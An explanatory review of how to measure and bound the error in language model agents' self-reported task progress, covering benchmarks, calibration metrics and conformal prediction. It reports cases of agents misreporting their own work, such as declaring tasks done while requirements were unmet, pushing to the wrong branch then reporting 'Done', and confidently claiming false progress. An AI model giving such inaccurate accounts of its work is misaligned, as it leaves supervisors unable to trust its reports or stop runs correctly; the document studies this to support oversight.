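# Uncertainty quantification for language model self-reports of task progress

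## What is a progress report, and what would make it correct?

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. A progress report is the agent's own statement of how much of the task is done. Some agents work for hours, and the people and programs that supervise them often have little other information about their progress. Uncertainty quantification for progress reports means measuring how much the reports tend to differ from the truth, and attaching to each new report a range that contains the true value with a stated probability.

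An agent searching a large collection for every passage on some topic might report, after a dozen queries, that it has found 80% of them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, built a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) around this kind of search because the results don't show what the agent missed. If it missed the studies that contradict the ones it found, its summary will look like scientific consensus, and the reader will have no reason to doubt it. Somebody has to use the 80% figure to decide whether to let the agent continue, stop it and use what it has, or hand the rest to a person. Stopping is a bad mistake if the true share is 40%, while continuing mostly wastes money if it is 98%.

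In SeekerGym, the user decides when to stop. In many other agent frameworks, a signal from the model contributes directly to that decision, as *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) documents. The paper records a telecom support task that required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The agent called the function that declares the task done while the connection was running at 27.5 Mbps, and the software stopped the run.

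### Forms of report

SeekerGym asks for a fraction between 0 and 1. This is the most convenient form to study because subtracting the true value from it gives the size and direction of the error.

A list of met requirements holds more information than a fraction. Counting the items turns a list into a fraction, but a fraction doesn't show which requirements are met. If an agent claims that requirements 1 and 2 out of four hold, when 3 and 4 do, it has the right fraction but every item wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act in simulated homes and had them name the task requirements that currently held in every round. It counted a report as correct only if it matched the true set exactly.

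A stage label is coarser than either. Wang and colleagues had customer-service agents end each message with one of four tags, which indicated that the agent was still gathering information, that it was ready to act, that something had changed but the task was unfinished, or that nothing was left to do.

A bare claim of completion amounts to reporting a fraction of 1. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores this claim separately from the state of the simulated world, which exposes two opposite failures. An agent can report success when the task isn't complete, or it can complete the task without noticing, for example by switching on the required lamp and then wandering about until its steps run out. In office work, "done" can also mean different things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged its changes,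 passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked, so the programming was finished but the work had not been delivered.

Finally, an agent can estimate what remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents at every turn either to give lower and upper bounds on the budget they still needed, for instance in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or to declare the task impossible. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) did something similar with clock time, and it treats forecasting how long a task will take, judging afterwards how long it took, and working for as long as the user asked as three separate abilities. Dividing the time spent by the expected total gives the share of the budget used, which can differ from the share of the work done. For example, in 14 of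 158 reviewed runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent appeared to finish and then slept, so time passed without further work.

### Progress against the chance of success

A success forecast is a stated probability that the whole task will end in success, which makes it different from all of these. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the target as P(Y = 1 | h), where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and h is everything that has happened in the run so far. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) calls this P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and also allows the estimate to come from a second agent built on the same model.

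The correct progress report and the correct success forecast can differ by almost any amount. Suppose an agent has found 36 of the 40 relevant passages in a collection, and the last four are in a database that its search tool cannot open. If the task counts as a success only when the agent has found all 40, the correct progress report is 0.90 and the correct success forecast is about 0. At the start of an easy task, progress is 0 and success is nearly certain. A supervisor needs the progress report to judge whether the passages found so far are enough, and the success forecast to judge whether further spending is likely to lead to success.

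Progress reports and forecasts also differ in when they can be checked. A progress report is already true or false when the agent makes it, whereas a forecast can be checked only after the run ends, when every step of the run gets the same label. Yang and colleagues collected both at the same checkpoints (moments in a run at which the agent must report) and found that late in the run, agents increasingly overestimated their current progress while their forecasts got closer to the outcome. Much of the research on agents' confidence concerns forecasts, so applying its results to progress reports requires further argument.

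### What to divide by

Reporting progress as a fraction requires a denominator, and most real tasks don't have a predefined one. Researchers have used several denominators, and the choice changes what counts as an error.

When the total is known, true progress is the number of items found divided by that total. Kim and colleagues get a known total by treating one Wikipedia article as the whole topic. They split the article into N passages (46 on average), give the agent only the opening summary, and count how many of the N passages its queries retrieve. Some ordinary tasks also have a natural total. *StructAgent* (2026) includes a spreadsheet task with 21 empty cells, one for the host city of each of three conferences in each of seven years. The agent had filled 8 cells when it claimed to be finished, so its true progress was 8/21, or about 0.38. An auditing module rejected the claim.

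Someone searching the open literature has no list of everything relevant, so she can't calculate what share of it the agent has found. If she had such a list, she would have little need for the agent. Even in SeekerGym, true progress depends on where the similarity threshold is set. A query counts as finding a passage when their similarity score exceeds 0.65, and when Kim and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.60, the agent they tested finished with a higher share. Conveniently, a passage in SeekerGym stays found once a query has found it, so true progress never falls.

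In many tasks, though, finished work can be undone, so progress is better defined as the share of requirements satisfied *now*. In EmbodiedMonitor, the evaluation software checks the simulator's state after every action and labels the step as progress, no change or regression. If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key is progress and dropping it on the way is regression. Yang and colleagues also built in mishaps that cause regression, such as a held mop falling or the lights coming back on after the agent has turned them off. An agent that only counts its past successes will overestimate its progress in these cases, because it still counts successes that have since been undone.

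This definition is only as good as the list of requirements. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent for an item-by-item check of a feature and was told that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it immediately failed because a database column was missing. Either the list had no item for that case or the agent ticked one it had not properly tested, and the count doesn't show which. As a partial remedy for long coding runs, Anthropic described having the agent that will write the code and a second agent that will grade it agree on what "done" means before any code exists. In one instance, they agreed on 27 criteria for a single round of work. Fixing the list beforehand at least prevents it from being shortened later to match what was built.

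Both of these definitions count every item equally. If nine of ten requirements take an hour each and the last takes 31 hours, finishing the nine puts progress at 0.90 by count but 9/40, or about 0.23, by effort. An agent that reports 0.90 is exactly right by the first measure and far too high by the second. Project managers address this problem with earned value, the planned cost of the work completed so far. GAO's *What EVM Is*, from the audit office of the US Congress, explains that a common unit such as labour hours or dollars lets one add feet of cabling to tons of rebar and to design work. Progress is then Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if item i is finished and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its planned cost. This method requires a task already broken into well-defined parts, and someone has to supply the weights in advance.

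Progress can also be reported as a stage instead of a fraction, with the correct stage determined from the environment. Wang and colleagues replay the conversation up to the checkpoint in a fresh copy of the environment and derive the correct tag from what has changed, before looking at the agent's tag. This requires no total or weights, and it leaves little room for argument. But the tags are coarse, so a customer's phone with one of five faults repaired gets the same tag as one with four repaired. And if the agent has changed nothing, you can't tell from the database whether it is still gathering information or is ready to act, so the scoring accepts either tag.

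None of these is *the* true progress. An error figure means something only together with the definition behind it.

### Measuring the error

Let c be true progress and ĉ be reported progress. The table below gives six invented reports, each from a separate run of the 40-passage search. In each run, the agent also stated its chance of eventually finding all 40.

| Run | True progress c | Reported ĉ | Signed error ĉ − c | Stated chance of success | Succeeded? |
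|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.45 | 0.9 | no |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.9 | yes |
| C | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.6 | no |
| D | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.6 | no |
| E | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.9 | yes |
| F | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.6 | yes |

The signed error is positive when the agent overestimates. Bias is the average signed error, here (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.60) / 6 = 0, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 2.20 / 6, or about 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent reports 55% when it has found four passages and 30% when it has found 36, so a supervisor who believed it would make the wrong decision both early and late in the task. Bias is more informative when computed within groups, where it is +0.37 over the three early reports and −0.37 over the three late ones.

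A script that prints 0.50 every time would also have a bias of 0, and its mean absolute error would be about 0.28, which is lower than the agent's.

That script also meets a stricter standard. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a numerical prediction calibrated if it can be taken at face value. For progress, this means that true progress should average 0.60 across all cases with a report of 0.60. In the table it averages 0.275 (runs B and C), so the agent fails. The script passes because true progress averages 0.50 over all six runs, but it doesn't help distinguish a run that has barely begun from one that is nearly over.

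Calibration is therefore useful only alongside discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Gneiting and Resin split the mean squared error into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the spread of the true values and doesn't depend on the reports. To estimate these terms, they fit the curve that best predicts true values from reports without ever sloping downwards. In the table, higher reports tend to go with *lower* progress, so the curve is flat and discrimination is zero. The agent's mean squared error of 0.155 consists of 0.064 miscalibration and 0.091 uncertainty, while the script's is 0.091, all of it uncertainty.

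The usual summary for probabilities of a yes-or-no event is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. In the table, two of the three runs with a forecast of 0.9 succeeded (a gap of 0.23), as did one of the three with a forecast of 0.6 (a gap of 0.27), so the ECE is 0.25. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the result depends on how one draws the bins. To apply this form of ECE to a fraction, one must first turn the fraction into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reported list is exactly right.

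AUROC measures discrimination for the same kind of forecast, as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Of the nine success-failure pairs in the table, four are in the right order, four are ties and one is reversed, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 for every run, which uses the same trick as the script, would have an ECE of 0 here and an AUROC of 0.5.

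With agents, a score can also rank steps well for reasons unrelated to foresight, because some tasks are easier than others and some steps come nearer the end of a run. Hathidara found that a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC of 0.79 in one text-based household simulation. It is therefore useful to compute AUROC within a single task or, as Yang and colleagues also do, within a single trajectory (the full record of one run).

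The last measure, coverage, is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Each interval extends a half-width q̂ on either side of a report and is cut off at 0 and 1. The target coverage is written 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. Conformal prediction is a way to choose q̂ from past cases to reach that target. In the table, a half-width of 0.30 captures the true value for two of the six reports, and a half-width of 0.50 captures it for five.

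Intervals can achieve high coverage just by being wide. At a half-width of 0.50, the interval for run A stretches from 0.05 to 1, which is correct but too wide to be useful. *BAGEN* therefore gives an interval credit only if it contains the true remaining cost, and gives less credit the wider it is. Coverage is also an average, like bias, so it can hide where the misses fall. The wider interval misses only the report from run F, which was nearly finished.

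## How accurate are the reports models give now?

In 2024, agents' progress reports looked fairly accurate. In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that ran on Google's PaLM 2 model and operated an Android phone. At each step, the agent estimated how far the task had progressed, whether it had made a mistake and whether the task was done, and human annotators judged each answer right or wrong. Over 40 tasks, 87.4% of the progress estimates and 97.3% of the completion estimates were right. The completion figure is less impressive than it looks, because most steps come before the end of a task, so an agent that always answered "not done" would be right most of the time.

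Two studies from late 2026 replace the annotators with software that reads the state of the environment, and break down the results by how far the run has progressed. Both find large errors at particular points in a task, mostly overestimates in one study and mostly underestimates in the other.

### Household tasks with planted mishaps

Yang and colleagues tested eight multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on the same 100 tasks in simulated homes. Three of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the others were Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. The tasks ranged from a single gesture to jobs such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down, and the agent had between 2 and 15 rounds to finish.

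In each round, the agent received one first-person image, a text description of the visible objects, and a record of its earlier actions and reports. Before choosing its next action, it listed the requirements it had met, judged the effect of its last action, and forecast which requirements it would end up meeting. It gave a confidence for each answer, which for a list was the probability that the list was exactly right.

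The simulator could cause 17 kinds of mishap, such as stopping a walk early or making the agent drop what it was holding. Each eligible action had an 80% chance of a mishap, up to two or three per run. The agent got no error message, so it had to notice the mishap from the next image and object list. Eligible actions were fairly rare, so the average run had 0.924 mishaps and 49.1% of runs had none.

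Yang and colleagues divided each run's reports into early, middle and late thirds. In the late third, all eight models overestimated their current progress, by averages of 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The overestimates were smaller early on, possibly because no requirements are met yet and an agent can correctly report that without checking anything. Later, some requirements are met and others aren't, so the agent has to verify that its new actions worked and that its old results are still in place.

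In their reports on single actions, the models recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One agent, whose task was to wash its face and then eat bread, picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported with 96% confidence that this was progress. Another, which had to close a door and then sit down, sat down with the door still open and was 99% confident that this was progress. Others reported progress for opening a cupboard to look for something, or for entering a distance range they were already in.

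The mix of these errors varied by model. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71.3% of the false progress reports from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, while 53.6% of those from GPT-6.1 Terra involved the right object but an unmet condition. These shares are rough because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models tested, classified the errors.

The models also missed regressions. After a mishap made one agent drop its bread, it concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level hadn't changed. DeepSeek's model correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, but reported no change when the mop then fell. It gave 99% confidence both times.

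False progress reports also affect success forecasts. When a false report coincided with a revised forecast, the agent's estimate of how much it would finally complete rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

Gemini's average stated confidence in its lists of met requirements stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% throughout the run. The other seven models lowered theirs in the later stages, but by less than their accuracy fell. In the last third of the run, all eight models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy.

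Overconfident reports can still be useful if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect reports, and each entry is the range across the eight models. Only the first row covers progress reports themselves.

| What the agent reported | ECE | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met now | 0.05–0.23 | 0.63–0.93 | 0.56–0.95 |
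| Effect of the last action | 0.06–0.30 | 0.53–0.83 | 0.50–0.82 |
| Final outcome, before starting | 0.14–0.55 | 0.72–0.87 | – |
| Final outcome, during the run | 0.09–0.45 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Final outcome, looking back | 0.09–0.35 | 0.69–0.86 | – |

Models differed widely in how well their confidence separated correct reports from incorrect ones. GPT-6.1 Terra's confidence did this very well for its current lists (0.93), while Gemini's barely did (0.63). Every model's confidence did this less well for reports on the last action than for reports on current progress.

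Even the within-run figures may partly reflect the step number, as Hathidara's success forecasts did. Accuracy fell as runs went on, and most models also lowered their confidence, so a confidence score that fell with each step would score above 0.5 even if it did not otherwise distinguish right reports from wrong ones.

A second household benchmark, *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), points to the same weakness. It tested ten models on 870 tasks in two other simulators. The agent chose actions such as opening a cupboard or cleaning a plate, and a rule-based program carried them out and returned only images, with no indication of whether the action had worked. Agents stopped before the task was complete in 30.0% to 55.2% of their failed runs, and ran out of allowed actions in the rest.

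Wei and colleagues then told the agent whether its last action had worked, which raised the success rate by 6.8 to 12.4 points. Telling it the true state of every visible object raised the rate by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. These results fit the finding that agents have trouble judging what their own actions did, but they don't show that agents are worse at this than at recognizing the state of objects, because the two kinds of information differ in how directly they bear on the task.

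Agents in the same experiment also made the opposite error of carrying on after they had reached the goal. If they had stopped the first time the goal held, their success rates would have been up to 9.0 to 11.7 points higher. One small model, Molmo2-ER-4B, succeeded on only 2.6% of tasks and would have gained up to 9.8 points this way, so it may have carried on past the goal more often than it stopped there.

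### Stage tags in customer support

Wang and colleagues tested stage tags on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Most of their results come from its 114 telecom tasks, such as getting a customer's mobile data working again. They changed the benchmark only by telling the agent to end every message to the customer with one of the four tags.

Eleven deployments (each a model together with its settings) ran all 114 tasks. Four of them gave a tag in at most 10.1% of the messages that required one, and the other seven did so in at least 93.2%. The table shows how often those seven and Claude Opus 5, which contributed 106 tasks, were right.

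| Deployment | Before acting (%) | Mid-task (%) | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5 | ≈16 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4 | ≈54 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 94.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

(The approximate values leave out a few runs with only one mid-task report.)

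GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were nearly always right before changing anything and usually right once the task was done, but almost always wrong in between. Their accuracy also fell during this middle stretch, even though the correct tag stayed the same throughout. GPT-5.5 was right 21.7% of the time in the first fifth of the stretch and 7.3% in the last fifth.

Most of the wrong tags understated the agent's progress. In the five deployments that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong but well-formed tags meant that the agent had not yet changed anything, when it had. The remaining 10% to 18% were premature claims of completion.

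Errors also clustered by run. In 67% of GPT-4.1's runs with at least two mid-task reports, all of those reports were wrong. Ten wrong reports from one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence about an agent than ten from separate conversations. Wrong reports didn't necessarily harm the work. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem although both of its mid-task reports were wrong.

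GPT-6 Astra shows the reverse pattern. It was right at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 65 of the 135 where the task was complete. Of its 70 errors, 60 fall into two groups. In 18 cases, the correct ending was to transfer the customer to a person. The benchmark counts the task as complete after the transfer, though the customer's problem remains, but Astra never reported it as complete. In the other 42 cases, the fix had worked but the customer had not yet said so, and Astra again never reported completion. At the remaining 75 checkpoints where the task was complete, it was right 65 times.

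Its 48.1% therefore partly reflects a disagreement over when a support task counts as complete. A careful human agent might also wait for the customer to confirm that the phone works. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by searching for keywords such as "fixed" and "thanks", so the grouping is approximate and doesn't establish why Astra waited.

Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format the instruction hadn't asked for, so the original scoring program could not read any of its tags. The table's figures for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from a second pass that removed the wrapper. A supervising program that expected a plain tag at the end of the message would have received nothing usable from Astra.

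### Missing reports and wrong reports

In a live conversation, researchers can't choose where the checkpoints fall. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Each script fixes everything up to the checkpoint, including the agent's earlier turns, and the model under test writes only the next turn.

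The agent must report its progress at four checkpoints in each scenario: while it is waiting for information, when it is ready to act, after the first step, and when everything is done. Seven deployments answered each checkpoint 20 times in each of two tag formats. A turn counted as correct only if the agent wrote a message instead of calling a tool, included a readable tag and chose the right stage.

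Six of the seven models were far less accurate before the task was finished, by 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gap. It was correct 97.9% of the time when everything was done, 1.2% when it was ready to act, and 2.9% after the first step. GPT-5.5 showed no clear gap.

This resembles the mid-task drop on τ²-bench, but the errors differ. In StageIF, the agents mostly left out the tag or went straight to the next tool call. A supervisor can see that a report is missing, but can't tell from a report alone that it is wrong. The agents chose a wrong stage in at most 13.6% of turns at the checkpoint after the first step, and in under 2% at the others.

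Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They added the true stage to the agent's context. If the agents had failed because they didn't know the stage, this should have solved the problem. For the six deployments with a clear gap, even the most favourable estimate consistent with the data closed no more than a sixth of it.
- They replaced the four tags with a single constant one, so that the agent no longer had to choose. This didn't close the gap either, and four deployments did worse by 12 to 22 points.
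- They put a reminder at the end of the conversation, right before the agent's turn. At the two checkpoints where the agent could act, missing tags fell from 25.4% to 16.6% of turns, but tool calls in place of a report stayed at about half. The largest overall gain for any deployment was 9.3 points.
- They switched on extended reasoning in four deployments. Accuracy at the unfinished checkpoints changed by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

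When asked only to put a marker in the final reply, nine deployments did so 99.0% of the time, but the agents rarely interrupted their work to report. StageIF's low scores therefore reflect whether an agent will stop and report more than whether it can track its progress.

Follow-up questions support this distinction. When agents had left out the tag, Wang and colleagues asked them directly for the stage. Of the 2,654 answers, 98.12% were right, although the correct answer was always "needs information". When they asked the same question of agents that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the error.

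### Changing the context but not the progress

In another StageIF test, Wang and colleagues kept true progress fixed and changed what the agent could still do. In both versions, only the first of two steps was done, so the correct tag was the one for unfinished work. In the control version, the agent had the tool for the second step and was responsible for using it. In the altered version, the tool was gone, and a field in the previous tool's output assigned the second step to another system.

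Across nine deployments, with about 2,100 responses in each version, the rate of false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. It rose in every deployment, by between 9.2 and 87.6 percentage points.

Some of this increase came from the agents reporting more often. With no further action to take, they gave a tag in 75.8% of responses, up from 30.7%. But each tag was also more likely to falsely claim completion. About a fifth did so in the control version (6.2 out of 30.7), compared with 85% in the altered version.

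Wang and colleagues point out that these agents may have meant only that they had nothing left to do, which was true, so the agents hadn't necessarily lost track of the task. But if a program stops the whole job when it receives the completion tag, the second step is left undone. The same problem can arise when an agent hands part of its work to another agent.

The first version of the test removed the tool and reassigned the step at the same time, so Wang and colleagues ran a second version on eight deployments that varied the two separately. Each change led to more reports and more false completions. Removing the tool also raised the share of fully correct responses by 0.3 to 18.7 points, depending on the deployment, because some of the extra reports had the right tag.

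### Estimates of time

Time estimates are a different kind of self-report, but they matter for any agent that measures progress as time used divided by time needed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them and then timed the work. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the true times.

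GPT-5 typically overestimated how long its work would take by 7.8 times at minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the work taking longer at high effort, and so coming closer to the time the model had guessed.

Those models are now old. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested current agents on 222 tasks and found smaller errors in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

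The agents did much better when asked afterwards how long a run had taken, as long as the record of the run contained timestamps. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with timestamps and rose to 5.38 when the researchers removed the time cues, mostly because of short question-answering tasks. The agents had apparently worked out the duration from the timestamps.

An agent that overestimates the total time will underestimate its progress. If it expects a job to take 15 minutes and the job takes 5, it will estimate that it is 33% done just as it finishes, unless it revises the forecast. Neither study collected progress estimates, so this is an inference from their time forecasts.

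### Why do the errors point in different directions?

Agents in simulated homes overstated their progress late in a run. Agents in telecom support mostly understated theirs, with older agents doing so in the middle of the task and newer ones at the end.

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both studies. In the homes, it overestimated its late progress, like the other seven models. In telecom support, its errors were mostly underestimates. It reported a stage it had already left in 78% of its mid-task errors and in every wrong tag after completion. GPT-6 Astra was similarly inconsistent. It tended to underreport the completion of telecom tasks, yet 30.0% of its failures in Wei and colleagues' household tasks came from stopping too soon.

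Differences in reasoning effort complicate these comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran their models at high effort, while Wang and colleagues ran Gemini and Astra at the lowest effort available. Gemini has no fixed tendency to report too high or too low, but part of the change between the two studies could come from the effort setting.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies group the reports. Yang and colleagues group them by time, and Wang and colleagues by the true stage of the task. An agent can't overestimate its progress on a completed task, so any error there is an underestimate. For example, an agent might always report 0.8 in the last third of each run, when half of the runs are truly at 1.0 and half at 0.4. The agent looks overconfident when its reports are grouped by time, with a bias of +0.10, but cautious among the completed runs alone, with a bias of −0.20.

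This doesn't account for the mid-task tags, which could be wrong in either direction. But two of the three wrong tags available mid-task name an earlier stage, so an agent that picked among them at random would underestimate its progress 67% of the time. The observed rate was 82% to 90%, so the agents did lean towards earlier stages, though less strongly than the raw figures suggest.

Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguity in what the tags mean. Suppose an agent has repaired one of three faults and is asking the customer about the second. It is gathering information, but the correct tag is the one for a task that is under way and unfinished. An agent that tags the current sub-problem instead of the whole task will seem to have fallen back to an earlier stage. The errors are concentrated in tasks with several faults. In the main family of such tasks, every mid-task tag was wrong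 in 39 of 49 GPT-4.1 runs, compared with 13 of 25 runs in a simpler family. This evidence is only suggestive, since tasks with several faults may differ in other ways. A list of requirements avoids the ambiguity because it always covers the whole task.

The tasks also give agents different information about their own actions. In the simulated homes, a mishap can cancel an action or undo earlier work without an error message, while the agent's history still records the attempt. An agent that relies on its history will then overestimate its progress. However, this can't be the only cause, since about half of the household runs had no mishaps, and an agent can also make mistakes without one, such as eating the wrong vegetable. Yang and colleagues don't report late-stage results separately for runs with and without mishaps, so the size of the effect is unknown.

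The best evidence that accuracy depends on the task comes from Claude Opus 5, which used almost the same four tags in two settings. It was right at 63.6% of completed checkpoints in telecom support and at 98.8% in StageIF, where the script clearly shows that both steps have succeeded. It therefore doesn't under-report completion in general, even though it does so at the end of telecom tasks.

Neither study asked the same agents for both a requirement list and a stage tag at the same moments of the same runs, so their results don't separate the effect of the format from that of the task. For now, anyone who wants to correct an agent's reports has to measure the direction of the error for that agent, that kind of task and that form of report.

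## How does conformal prediction put a guaranteed interval around a report?

Suppose a team has records of past tasks with both the progress an agent reported and the true progress, measured separately. The records show how far the reports tend to be from the truth, so it is reasonable to expect the next report to be off by a similar amount. Conformal prediction uses the past errors to set the half-width of an interval around the next report. This interval is guaranteed to contain the true progress with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

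Vovk, Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a faster version in 2002 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The original version, full conformal prediction, requires retraining the model for every candidate value of the answer, which is impractical for a language model. The faster version is called split conformal prediction (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, 2016). A statistician who builds a model from scratch has to fit it on one part of the data and measure its errors on the other. A language model is already trained, so the team can use all its measured cases for the errors.

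### The procedure

1. Collect n past cases with a reported progress ĉ and a known true progress c. These cases are the calibration set.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the report fits the truth. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |c − ĉ|.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The k-th score is the half-width q̂.
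4. When the agent makes a new report ĉ, output the interval from ĉ − q̂ to ĉ + q̂, and cut off any part below 0 or above 1.

Cutting the interval to the range 0 to 1 in the last step can't exclude the true value, because true progress is never below 0 or above 1. Kim and colleagues apply this procedure in SeekerGym, following the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

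As an example, take 19 invented cases with the following signed errors, ĉ − c, listed from the smallest error to the largest regardless of sign:

+0.02, −0.03, +0.05, +0.06, −0.08, +0.09, +0.11, −0.12, +0.14, −0.16, +0.18, +0.20, −0.22, +0.25, +0.28, −0.31, +0.35, −0.41, +0.58

For a target of 90%, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest absolute error is 0.41. A new report of 0.55 gets the interval from 0.14 to 0.96, and a report of 0.80 gets 0.39 to 1.

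With so few cases, the choice of target makes a large difference. At 80%, k is 16 and the half-width falls to 0.31. At 95%, k is 19, so the half-width is the largest error, 0.58. The interval around a report of 0.55 then covers the entire scale from 0 to 1.

With nine cases and a target of 90%, k = 10 × 0.9 = 9. The half-width is again the largest error, so a single unusual case sets the width of every interval. With eight cases, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The method then sets q̂ to infinity, which for progress means an interval from 0 to 1. The calibration set needs at least (1 − α)/α cases, as Marques F. (2023) notes in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. That is 9 cases for a target of 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

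### Why the interval reaches its target

If someone also measured the true progress of the new case without telling the supervisor, there would be n + 1 scores, n from the calibration set and one from the new case. We assume for now that no two are equal.

The score is the distance between the report and the truth, so the interval contains the truth exactly when the new score is no larger than q̂. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score, which means the new score must be among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, a new error of 0.40 in the example would rank 18th out of 20 and the interval would contain the truth, but an error of 0.42 would rank 19th and the interval would miss it.

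If the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the k smallest is then

P(the interval contains c) = k / (n + 1).

Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the coverage, k/(n + 1), is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In the example, the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

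Eight cases are too few for 90% coverage. The new score is larger than all eight calibration scores with probability 1/9, so even using the largest error as the half-width gives only 8/9, or 88.9%. Using n instead of n + 1 in the formula would also give too little coverage. With ten cases, it would select the ninth smallest error, which is large enough for 90% of the calibration set but only 9/11, or 82%, of new cases. Using n + 1 selects the tenth, which gives 10/11, or 91%.

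### Where the assumptions enter

The claim that every rank is equally likely depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the n + 1 cases is the same in whatever order they are arranged. If someone shuffled the cases and removed the dates, a reader should do no better than chance at picking out the new one.

Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but cases can also be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a company has 200 finished runs, each with one report, and pays to measure the true progress in 50 of them, chosen at random. These 50 are not independent draws, because no run can be chosen twice, but they are exchangeable with the other 150, so the guarantee applies to a report from any one of those 150. It may not apply to next year's runs if the tasks are harder or the company has switched models by then.

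Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* that exchangeability is unrealistic in much of language generation, because each word depends on the ones before it. Progress reports avoid this problem if each run counts as one case and contributes only one report. The one-report limit matters because errors cluster by run, as in the telecom conversations. Kim and colleagues avoided this clustering by assembling partly finished searches at random instead of taking them from agents' actual runs.

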